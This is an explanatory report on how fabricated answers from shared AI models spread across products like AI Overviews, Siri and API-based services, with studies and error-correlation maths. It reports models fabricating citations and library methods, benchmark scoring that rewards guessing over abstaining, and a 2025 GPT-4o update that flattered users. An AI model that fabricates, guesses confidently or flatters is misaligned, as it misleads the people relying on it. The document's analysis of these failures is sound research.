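# How fabricated answers spread when one AI model is built into many products

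## What a fabricated answer is and how one model comes to serve many products

A fabricated answer is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact without reliable support. Researchers usually call it a hallucination. Chatbots have produced fabricated answers from the start. They have become rarer, but each one can now spread further because many products use the same models. A few developers train these large models, and either they or their customers run the products. The same model's mistake can then appear in a search engine, a phone and an office program on the same day.

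Suppose a parent asks Google whether to call a doctor after their child bumps their head. Google may show an AI Overview, a summary that one of its Gemini models writes above the ordinary results. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google such a question for *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of health answers. The Overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that instruction. Suppose the parent also asks a phone assistant, such as Apple's Siri, which uses Gemini-based models, and hears the same advice, while a software agent with access to the family calendar sets an alarm for every half hour of the night. The parent seems to have three sources that agree, but if related models produced all three responses, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

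The auditors found only that the citations did not support the advice, not that the advice was wrong. Grounding is the degree to which the sources supplied or cited for a statement support it. An ungrounded statement may still be true, and a well-grounded one may repeat an error in its source.

### What sits inside an AI product

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which text is likely to follow. It builds an answer from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The answer depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the product. Training begins with pretraining on a very large body of text. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train once on broad data and then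 adapt to many tasks.

A model can be adapted through fine-tuning or a system prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples, such as medical conversations. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the product's maker places before every question, usually out of the user's sight. It might tell the model to answer only questions about a bank's own accounts, but it doesn't change the weights. Two products can therefore differ in name, tone and permitted subjects while using the same weights to produce their answers. In this report, a shared model is one whose weights, or close derivatives of them, are used in several products.

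A model's parametric memory is what it can state from its weights alone. Many products add retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents that match the question and gives them to the model with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. Google's AI Overviews work this way. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes a custom Gemini model that works with Google's ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people and things. In an agent, the model's output also triggers actions, such as running code or filling in a form. The calendar agent in the example acts on the bad advice, and the parent may never read the sentence that led to the alarms.

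### Invented, copied and misjoined claims

Some fabricated answers have no identifiable source. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, with no web search. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama gave three different titles and dated them 2002, 2005 and 2007. All the titles were wrong, and the correct year was 2001. Models also fabricate answers to programming questions. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on coding requests that involved impossible feats or plausible-sounding things that do not exist. One of the larger models, gpt-oss 120B, supported its answer with an invented quotation that it attributed to an Intel manual. Even the model with the lowest rate of fabrication invented standard library methods for a task that had a real solution. An invented method tends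 to fail when somebody runs the program, but an invented quotation can remain in the documentation for years.

Other false claims come from an existing source. A model can copy a falsehood from its training text, which Kalai and colleagues describe as "garbage in, garbage out", or from a page retrieved to answer the question. In the second case, the false answer may match its citation perfectly.

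Some fabricated answers combine true details into a false claim, such as a surgeon's biography that includes the criminal record of another person with the same name, or a real quotation attributed to the wrong newspaper. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of ChatGPT Search that found confident misattribution in most of the cases it tested. These errors are hard to catch because a reader who looks up each detail separately will find it confirmed.

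How far a false claim can spread depends on its origin. If a model invented the claim, any product that runs on the same weights can produce it too, whereas unrelated models would often invent something else, as they did with the dissertation. A claim copied from a page can appear in the products of rival developers that have only that page in common. Readers can rarely tell from the wording whether a claim was invented or copied.

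### Why models fabricate

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trace the problem to two stages of training. The pretraining half of the account is statistical. Imagine an easier task than writing: given a finished statement, label it valid or erroneous. Any language model can do this after a fashion, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model assigns it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that sorts statements badly must then also generate errors, and the authors prove a lower bound for how many:

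err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of generated statements that are false, and err_iiv is the error rate on the sorting task ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that would sound plausible. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text at that threshold, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. For birthdays, the middle term is also tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The main remaining term is the sorting error, which is large for any birthday the training text never mentions, because no pattern in the other birthdays helps identify it.

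As a rule of thumb, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once gives an estimate of how many facts the text left out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The model should get Einstein's birthday right because it appears so often in the text, but it may get the birthday wrong for someone mentioned only in an obituary.

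None of this makes fabrication inevitable in a finished product. As the paper points out, a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never fabricates. Developers could also teach a model to abstain during post-training, the second stage of training. The paper attributes their not having fully done so to the way models are tested. Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

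Suppose a test has 100 questions. Two models answer the same 60 correctly, and on the remaining 40 any guess has a one in ten chance of being right. One model guesses on all 40 and gets 4 right and 36 wrong, while the other doesn't answer them.

| Points for a wrong answer | Model that guesses | Model that abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the usual rule) | 64 | 60 |
| −1 | 28 | 60 |
| −9 | −260 | 60 |

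Under the usual rule, the model that gave 36 false answers ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each test and deducting t/(1−t) points for each error. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1−p) · t/(1−t) points on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty of 1 in the table corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and the penalty of 9 to a threshold of 90%. Kalai and colleagues also checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining.

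The incentive argument seems sound, but it explains a general tendency, not how often any particular product fabricates answers. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, does subtract points for wrong answers but not for refusals. Its "hallucination rate" is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, which also include those it partially answered or refused to answer. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%, so a low rate evidently does not require wide knowledge.

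The most accurate model on the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which would be more than half of the questions it missed. In November 2025, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis (2025) reported was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The firm has since changed the questions, so the comparison is rough, but the best models appear to fabricate far less than they did a year ago.

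The wording of a question also affects how often models fabricate. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that do not exist. The models described a concept as if it were real 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, but 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. The main models tested were older open ones, and their rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. Models that abstained more on imaginary concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, which is a drawback for a company selling a helpful assistant.

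A model also doesn't give the same answer every time. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai in three attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on simple tasks in groups of four close variants. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but the share of groups with all four variants right on four tries each averaged only 85.8%. Most of the errors were in reading images, so the result is more about general reliability than invented facts. Still, it suggests that two products built on one model won't necessarily repeat the same falsehood, and that a developer who sees one correct answer has learned fairly little about how reliably the model answers that question.

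People who should check do not always do so. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), prominent law firms were still submitting court filings that contained fabricated material as late as April 2026.

### How many people one supplier reaches

Google is the clearest case. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, said in May 2026 that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users (Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*), up from the 2 billion Google reported in July 2025. AI Mode, a conversational form of Google Search, had passed 1 billion. The Gemini app reached 1 billion by October (Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). These audiences surely overlap, so adding the figures would count some people more than once.

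Google shows an Overview for only some searches, and more often when the query is a question. Xu and colleagues sent 55,393 trending queries from the United States in the spring of 2026 and got an Overview for 13.7% of them. For queries phrased as questions, the figure was 64.7%. In the health audit by Agnoli and colleagues, which used long, conversational questions, it was 96.4%.

Google also sells its models to other firms through an API, which lets one company's software send text to another company's model and get the output back. By July 2026 more than 9 million developers a month were building with Google's models, and nearly 90% of the hundred largest American companies used its Gemini Enterprise platform, whose named customers included PepsiCo, HSBC and Macy's (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*). According to Rijo, API traffic had risen to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute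 by October, more than four times the level of a year earlier. OpenAI sells its models in much the same way. The launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* lists ChatGPT, OpenAI's own API, Microsoft Azure and Amazon's Bedrock service as ways to reach the same model.

The concentration of the whole market is harder to establish. Rijo cites estimates by the measurement firm Comscore for seven assistants in the United States. ChatGPT received 50% of all prompts in June 2026 and Gemini 30%, compared with 70% and 17% in January. Their combined share fell only from 87% to 80%. Comscore gave no margins of error, and its figures cover assistants that people open by name, which leaves out shop, bank and clinic websites that use a model in the background.

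Products that share a brand can also run different models. "Gemini" is the name of a family with several sets of weights. Overviews use a custom version, and since October 9, 2026, free accounts in the Gemini app have had only the light Flash-Lite model. But Google's products do share some models. In May 2026, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash across its own products and its API on the same day, and it used 3.5-series models for new Search features and for Spark, a personal agent.

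### Why companies share models

The obvious reason many products share one model is that building a leading model costs far more than renting one. Alphabet expected to invest $180 billion to $190 billion in 2026, about six times what it spent in 2022 (Pichai). That budget also pays for the data centres that answer users' questions, so it isn't the cost of a single model, but it gives an idea of who can afford to compete at the top. Customers can rent a model by the token. Pichai advertised Gemini 3.5 Flash at less than half the price of comparable models, and for many uses the customer may only need to write a system prompt and connect the model to the company's documents.

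Quality is another reason to reuse a model. A hospital or law firm seldom has enough text of its own to train a good model from scratch, and Bommasani and colleagues expected reuse to bring the largest gains in fields like these, where data for the specific task are scarce. They also saw that an improvement to the common model would benefit every product built on it, and that a flaw would spread to the same products. In 2021 this was largely a prediction, since few products yet ran on such models. The spread of flaws is the starting point of the argument against monoculture, which is the reliance of many products on one model or on very similar ones.

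## What each product inherits from the shared model

A typical product has six layers: the base weights, fine-tuning, a system prompt, a retrieval system, filters, and randomness in word choice. Errors in the base weights can spread to every product built on the model, but a product's other layers can hide or correct them before they reach the user. Errors in those other layers usually stay in one product.

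### From the weights to the screen

Suppose pretraining left a model with the wrong birthday for a minor poet. Every product that runs on those weights inherits a tendency to give that birthday, rather than a stored sentence containing it. For any input, the weights determine a probability for each possible next token. A product that puts different text before the question gets different probabilities, so the wrong birthday may come up often in one product and rarely in another.

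Fine-tuning can remove an inherited error or add a new one. If a clinic trains its copy of a model on outdated dosage tables, the resulting errors stay in that copy. The developer's post-training happens before customers get the model, so they all inherit any flaw it introduces, such as a tendency to guess when unsure. Customers often fine-tune lightly, to get a certain tone or improve a narrow task, and this would probably not correct an inherited error like the poet's birthday.

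System prompts and filters normally belong to one product. A system prompt instruction to answer only from the company's documents may prevent the product from giving the false birthday, while an instruction to always give a direct answer may lead the product to give it. A filter is separate software that blocks certain questions or answers, such as instructions for making a weapon. Few filters would catch a wrong birthday, because it looks like any other birthday.

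These outer layers can make a large difference. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement began with real evolutionary theory and ended with unsupported claims about ethnic groups and migration. They submitted it repeatedly in February 2026, through the API and by hand on the free websites.

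| Model | Average score through the API | Average score on the web |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.0 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 48.8 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0 | 17.0 |

The web average for Grok 4.1 Fast is a little misleading, since 13 of the 15 answers were 0 and the other two were 40 and 42. Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a breakdown rather than a judgement, and they do not know what caused the gap between the web and API scores. It could have been the system prompt, a filter or a switch to another version of the model. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave almost the same scores on the web as through the API. Refusals can also differ between the two: in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 declined to give a score in all 15 attempts on the web but answered 25 every time through the API. The study covers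 a single topic and measures credibility ratings, not invented facts, so it is better evidence of how far the outer layers can move an answer than of how often they do.

Retrieval determines which pages the model reads, and an error copied from a page reaches only the products that fetch that page. Even two products from one company may fetch different pages. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues ran 11,500 queries in December 2025 through Google Search and through Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they reached by API with web search switched on. They compared the sources of the AI Overviews with those of Gemini by Jaccard similarity, the number of pages on both lists divided by the number on either, and the average was 0.11. Each system returned between nine and ten pages per query, so the lists had about two pages in common. Two runs of the same system differed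 far less, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

OpenAI's products show a similar pattern. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3 Instant 401 multiple-choice questions through both ChatGPT and the API. With web search on, only 4% of the pages cited for a question were cited by both. For shopping advice, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that about four in five of the pages behind ChatGPT's answers came from websites that only the app or only the API had used. The share for Gemini was slightly higher. A page with false information may therefore mislead one product without reaching the other.

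Two answers can disagree even on the same screen. Google sometimes shows both an AI Overview and a Featured Snippet, a passage taken from a web page, above its ordinary results. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined 322 searches about baby care and pregnancy that produced both, and found that 32.3% of the pairs were inconsistent. Most of the inconsistencies were mismatched numbers or differences in the conditions attached to the advice. Only 1.8% of the pairs were yes-or-no contradictions.

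Search can correct an inherited error, but it doesn't always help. In the experiment by Encarnación and colleagues, accuracy through the API on SafetyBench, a set of safety questions, fell from 88.5% without search to 80.6% with it.

### The role of chance

The last layer is random sampling. Before each token, the model gives every candidate a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

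p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of candidate i and T is the temperature, a setting that the product's maker can often choose. As a simplified example, suppose a birthday is one token and the model has only two candidate dates for the poet, with the false one scoring one point higher. The product gives the false date 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5, and the rate approaches 100% as T approaches 0. A low temperature therefore makes both right and wrong answers more repeatable.

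Chance can also hide an error that several products share. If three products each give the same false answer to a question 30% of the time, a user who asks each of them once will get it from all three only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if a thousand people ask each product, each product will give the false answer about 300 times.

Real products vary less than this on most questions. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) asked five models 270 questions, ten times each, and counted a model as consistent on a question if its ten responses tended to support one another. Llama 4 was consistent on 97.4% of the questions and Qwen 3, the least consistent model, on 89.6%. Good answers could still conflict, as when Claude 4.7 was asked whether HTTPS makes a website safe. In one run it answered that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and the validity of the domain, and in another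 that HTTPS guarantees only encryption.

Models give some wrong answers very consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looked at a small set of hard science questions on which gpt-4.1 and a Claude model had chosen the same wrong option. gpt-4.1's agreement with itself on these questions averaged at least 0.84, where 1 means the same choice in every run, so asking again would rarely have exposed the error.

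Random sampling also doesn't explain most of the differences between an app and an API. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared how readily models flatter or side with the user. When the researchers repeated their 12 comparisons for Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek with the API's temperature at 0, none changed in statistical significance.

### How much gets through

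Encarnación and colleagues also compared answers from ChatGPT and the API with web search off, so any differences came mainly from the system prompt, the filters and chance. On BBQ, a test of social bias, two answers from the API differed 8.9% of the time, two from ChatGPT differed 10% of the time, and one from each differed 13% of the time. Changing the product added only about three percentage points to the existing variation.

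These figures also give a rough minimum for shared errors. ChatGPT got 20.9% of its BBQ answers wrong and the API got 18.1% wrong. The sum, 39%, counts pairs with two wrong answers twice and pairs with one wrong answer once. The two answers differ whenever only one is wrong, and they differed in 13% of pairs, so at most 13% of pairs had exactly one wrong answer. Both answers were therefore wrong in at least (39 − 13) / 2 = 13% of pairs. If the errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 4% of pairs (0.209 × 0.181).

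At least 62% of ChatGPT's errors on this test therefore had a counterpart in the API. Some of the overlap must come from questions that are hard for any model, and multiple-choice questions give a model little chance to invent an answer. Still, the overlap suggests that a company that rents a model and adds only a system prompt should expect to inherit most of the model's mistakes.

### Which Gemini?

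The Gemini model behind a Google product can change from month to month, and even from one question to the next. Until January 2026, a router sent only the hardest AI Overviews questions to Gemini 3 and the rest to other models, according to Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews*. That month, Google made Gemini 3 the default for AI Overviews worldwide, according to its *Just ask anything*. On November 12, Gemini 4 Hydrogen became the default in AI Mode for all users, but AI Overviews again used the newer model only for the hardest questions (Southern (2026), in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*).

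Other Google products have moved to the Gemini 4 family at different times. In October, Google gave paying subscribers Gemini 4 Argon in AI Mode and made the same model available to developers and businesses and in the Gemini app (Southern, 2026, *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode For Pro & Ultra Subscribers*). Search Live, which answers spoken questions, was running on Gemini 4 Live by December 2 (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Live Now Uses Gemini 4*).

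A subscriber who checks an answer from Argon in AI Mode by asking Argon in the Gemini app is probably using the same weights twice. Someone with a free account who checks an AI Overview in the app is more likely to be comparing two models, because the app's free tier runs Flash-Lite and the Overviews use a custom version. Those models may still share errors, because models in one family are usually trained on much of the same text, and developers often train small models on the answers of larger ones. If the custom version is a lightly fine-tuned copy of a public Gemini model, it would keep most of that model's factual errors, while a small model trained separately would have more gaps of its own.

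### Siri AI's debt to Gemini

Siri AI, the new version of Apple's assistant, is a harder case because two companies built its models. In a joint statement with Apple in January, Google (2026) announced that the next Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". When Apple presented the models in June, its software chief, Craig Federighi, said that Apple used none of the models that Google deploys to its customers and did not use Google Search as its knowledge base (MacRumors, *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*, 2026). For current events, Siri AI relies on Apple's own World Knowledge Service.

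Apple describes a family of five models, two that run on the device and three on servers. All five started from what the company calls a "common initial foundation" before specializing. According to MacRumors, Apple's AI vice president, Amar Subramanya, said the company had refined four of the five with outputs from Google's most advanced Gemini models. This is a form of distillation, in which developers train one model on a strong model's answers.

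Distillation can pass on errors without copying weights. If Gemini invents a date in one of the training answers and nobody removes it, Apple's models learn the date as if it were correct. They may also learn Gemini's manner, including any tendency to answer when it should abstain. But an error that never appears in the training answers can't spread this way. Apple also trained the models on licensed and public data, from which they could have learned the right answer or a different wrong one.

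The relationship could be closer than that. Apple's description leaves open whether the common foundation began as Gemini weights, and the origin of the fifth and most capable model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, is the least clear. Subramanya said only that its quality was similar to that of Google's best models. The Next Web's *Apple rebuilt Siri on Google's AI and Nvidia's chips* says Siri runs on a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, while *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* says all five models were distilled from unspecified Gemini models. If Cloud Pro is a modified Gemini, Siri AI and Google's products share a model for the most demanding requests. If Apple only distilled Cloud Pro from Gemini, the link is weaker and depends on which Gemini answers were used in training.

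Federighi's statement is easier to interpret for retrieved answers than for those the models generate from memory. Siri AI and AI Overviews look things up in different systems, so Siri AI won't necessarily repeat an error that Google's system copies from an obscure page, though it could if Apple's service finds the same page. Apple's smallest model has only 3 billion parameters, compared with the trillion or more attributed to the largest. It probably lacks many facts that a large Gemini model has stored, so some of its fabricated answers will not come from Gemini.

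For the parent whose child bumped their head, matching advice from an AI Overview and Siri AI would be some confirmation, though weak. The parent couldn't tell which of Apple's models had answered, because software on the phone selects one based on how difficult the request is and what personal information it needs. These accounts don't specify which Gemini models supplied the training answers, how many there were or how Apple checked them, and they don't compare the two assistants' mistakes. Apple promised more details in a technical report.

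### Experiments on inheritance

Researchers have tested more directly whether systems with shared parts fail together. Their experiments mostly used models that sort inputs into categories, whose errors are easy to count.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) first examined shared training data. They used 1,000 German credit records, data on 21,790 American law students and a US Census survey of 3.6 million people. For each dataset, they trained separate models to predict two or three things about each person, such as whether the person had a job and whether they had health insurance. The models either all learned from the same sample of people or each learned from its own sample of the same size, drawn from the same pool. The researchers tried four types of model and ran each comparison 25 times. They counted the people for whom every model was wrong and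 divided that count by the number expected if the models had erred independently.

Models trained on data from the same people were generally more likely to fail the same individuals than models trained on separate samples. Overall accuracy was almost identical in the two groups, so testing the models one at a time would have missed the difference. The effect did not appear everywhere. The counts are unstable because few people were failed by every model, and the difference nearly disappeared with large samples.

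The results for shared foundation models were mixed. For images, the team trained one model to spot earrings in photographs of celebrities and another to spot necklaces. They built each pair in three ways: from scratch, by fine-tuning all the weights of an image model called CLIP, or by "probing", which leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on top. The models trained from scratch failed together the most, followed by the probed models and then the fine-tuned ones. The researchers had expected probing to produce the most joint failures and training from scratch the fewest. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the scratch models had picked up quirks of the small celebrity dataset, while CLIP's much broader training protected the others.

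For text, they adapted a language model called RoBERTa to four tasks, including sorting film reviews and detecting hate speech. Probing, which left all of RoBERTa's weights unchanged, again led to more joint failure than fine-tuning, which could change every weight. A third method, BitFit, left 99.92% of the weights unchanged, yet its results were about the same as full fine-tuning's. The proportion of weights that two products have in common is evidently a poor guide to how many errors they share. Because the four tasks used different texts, the researchers could compare failures only between groups of texts, sorted by whether they mentioned men or women. They also had no text models trained from scratch for comparison.

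In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) studied the problem from the perspective of insurers, for whom joint failures can mean many claims at once. They took eight image models and eight language models, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2, and fine-tuned each on four datasets. Each image task had 2,000 training and 500 test pictures, and each text task had 300 training and 300 test examples per category. They recorded each base model's error rate on every dataset, then checked whether models with higher error rates on one dataset also tended to have higher rates on another.

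In one study, image classifiers built on two VGG models made fewer errors than those built on two ResNet models on every dataset tested. Among the text tasks, error rates moved together for two sets of financial texts and a set of emotional messages, but less so for sorting news articles by subject. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning passes errors in foundation models on to the models built from them.

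The design doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Suppose products built on model A get 10% of financial texts and 12% of emotional messages wrong, while products built on model B get 30% and 35% wrong. This pattern would contribute to a high correlation, but it would show only that A is a better starting point than B. It couldn't show that two products fail on the same question, because the two tasks share no questions. Each correlation also uses only eight points, so even a coefficient of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.94.

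Neither study tested fabricated answers, and both compared products that do different jobs. Two general assistants built on one model are more alike than anything compared in these experiments, since they may use exactly the same weights to answer the same questions. The errors that ChatGPT and the API shared are better evidence about such assistants, although they come from one model and one test.

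### When one update changes many products

Developers replace their models every few months, and each replacement can suddenly introduce or remove an inherited error. A customer's software requests a model from the API by name. Some names refer to a fixed version, and others always lead to the newest one. Encarnación and colleagues, for instance, used a model called "gpt-5.3-chat-latest". A company that relies on such a name can get a different model without changing its own code. A company that uses a fixed version avoids unexpected changes, but its product keeps the old errors until the company switches, and suppliers eventually retire old versions.

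In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. The company withdrew the update within days. In its post-mortem, OpenAI traced the problem to a combination of training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a specific test for flattery. The fault was sycophancy rather than fabrication, but an update that made a model more willing to guess could reach users in the same way. It would be harder to notice, since a false date looks less odd than lavish praise.

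Changes to a system prompt have a narrower reach. In late October 2025, Scarso and colleagues got credibility scores ranging from 10 to 92 from Grok 4 on the web, with an average of 33.2. Two weeks later, the scores were between 70 and 75. Through the API, the average was 24.8 both times. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, had meanwhile reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompts, but the researchers found no official documentation. The steady API scores suggest that xAI had changed something in the web product and not the weights behind the API. People using the website had no notice of the change, which would not have affected products that other companies had built on the API.

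*Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Stein, 2026) announced the model for Search worldwide, but as with earlier Google releases, Search features used it to different extents. A staggered release gives the developer a chance to spot a fault before it reaches the next product. It also leaves several generations of a model in use at once, so a correction in one product may take weeks or months to reach another.

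### The difficulty of catching a shared invention

None of these studies traces a model's fabricated answer through several products at the same time. Such cases could be common, and outsiders might be unable to prove it.

An investigator would first have to know which products use the same weights. A bank or a shop doesn't have to name its supplier, and even a named product can run more than one model, as Google's does through routing. The investigator would also need to find the same false answer in each product before the models change, and any one attempt may miss it. Southern notes that Google introduced Gemini 4 Hydrogen two days into a core update, a broad revision of how Search ranks pages. If an answer changed that week, the cause could have been the new model, different pages or both.

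Two products can give the same false answer without sharing a model. Both might have retrieved the same false page, or two unrelated models might have learned the same popular misconception. An odd invention would be better evidence of a shared model than a common mistake. When three models made up titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, all three titles were different. If two products repeatedly gave the same invented title with web search off, unrelated models never gave it, and it did not already appear online, a shared model would be the most likely explanation.

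An outsider could run such a test with a few hundred obscure questions, but only on products that let users turn search off. The model's supplier is in a better position because it knows which customers use which version and handles the text that passes through its API. But privacy agreements may prevent it from searching customers' conversations for a falsehood, and it would need to know what to look for.

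## Why shared errors are worse than independent ones

Suppose ten products each get 5% of questions wrong. On average, 0.5 products will be wrong per question (10 × 0.05), whether they run on ten unrelated models or all repeat the answers of one. But the chance that all ten are wrong on the same question is about 1 in 10 trillion (0.05^10) if their errors are independent, and 1 in 20 if they share every error.

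Sharing errors also has an advantage, which is that fewer questions get a wrong answer from any product. If ten products are each wrong on 5% of questions and their errors are independent, at least one is wrong on about 40% of questions (1 − 0.95^10). If they share every error, this falls to 5%.

Most real products probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two products, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the number of wrong products is then

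kp(1 − p)(1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of products and p is the error rate of each. Every product contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, and the factor on the right adds the overlap between pairs.

| Correlation r | Expected number wrong | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.61 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.75 | 2.2 |

Because r describes only pairs of products, it doesn't determine how often all ten are wrong at once. If the products share one answer on half of all questions and answer independently on the rest, r is 0.5 and all ten are wrong on about 1 question in 40. Other patterns of overlap with the same r give different figures.

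The extra variance matters only if harm grows faster than the number of errors. If every wrong answer does the same amount of damage, bunching doesn't change the average total. Farming is one case where harm grows faster. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) models farms that follow the same advice and so over- or under-fertilise together, with costs that rise with the square of the combined imbalance. If the harm from the ten products rose with the square of the number that were wrong, the average harm would be the variance plus the squared mean, which is 0.725 for independent errors and 5 for fully shared ones, about seven times as much.

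Adding more products doesn't remove the risk that many will be wrong at once. If each of k products is wrong with probability p, and the errors of any two have correlation r, the share of products that are wrong has a variance of p(1 − p)(r + (1 − r)/k). This never falls below r · p(1 − p), however large k becomes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a similar floor among language-model agents in financial markets, whose shared behaviour leaves a risk that nobody can diversify away.

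### What a second opinion is worth

People who doubt an answer often ask another product. If each product is wrong on a share p of questions and their errors have correlation r, then by the definition of correlation both are wrong on a share p² + r · p(1 − p). Dividing by p gives p + r(1 − p), the chance that the second product is wrong when the first one is, which is when the user needs it to catch the error. With an error rate of 5%, this chance is 5% if the errors are independent, 52.5% at r = 0.5 and 100% at r = 1.

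Two wrong products mislead most when they give the same wrong answer. Anyone who asked two of the models that invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation would have noticed that the titles differed, but two products with the same weights might give the same title. The value of agreement therefore depends on r and on how often two wrong answers match. The figures below show the chance that an answer is false after a second product agrees with it, if a single answer has a 5% chance of being false.

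| Correlation r | Wrong answers match 10% of the time | Wrong answers always match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.28% |
| 0.5 | 0.28% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 0.52% | 5% |

Agreement is uninformative only in the bottom right corner, where the second product is a copy of the first. But a user will underestimate the risk about a hundredfold if they believe the products are independent and rarely invent the same thing when r is actually 0.5 and their wrong answers always match. The parent whose child bumped their head cannot tell which row or column applies.

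A company that has several software agents check each other's work can mistake their agreement for evidence that they are right. The Gradient Institute (2026), an Australian research organisation, warns that such agreement may be "an artefact of shared vulnerability rather than correctness". Using a rival developer's model doesn't remove the risk entirely, since Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that different models often choose the same wrong option.

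In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) examine why several attempts can be worth little more than one, as when a person applies to several banks or employers whose models all learned from the same data. When errors come from random choices made during training, retraining on the same data with fresh randomness can help. For one class of stable learning methods, they prove that the chance of every model failing shrinks exponentially with the number of models. Errors can also come from the data itself. If it includes nobody from a small group of qualified applicants, every model may reject that group, however many models there are. If a group makes up one person in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 people misses it entirely 37% of the time, and a sample of 5,000 does so less than 1% of the time.

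If a training text omits a minor poet's birthday, every model trained on that text will lack it. The models that Cohen and colleagues study answer only yes or no, so two wrong answers to the same question always match, but models that get a birthday wrong may give different dates.

### Measuring joint failure

Bommasani and colleagues call the ratio they used in their experiments a measure of outcome homogenization:

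H = (rate at which all systems fail) / (product of their separate failure rates)

H is 0 if the systems never all fail together, 1 if they all fail together as often as independent systems would, and above 1 if they do so more often. If two products each have an error rate of 5% and r = 0.5, both are wrong on 2.625% of questions. Independent products would both be wrong on 0.25%, so H is 10.5. For ChatGPT and OpenAI's API on the bias test, the overlap calculated earlier gives an H of at least 3.4.

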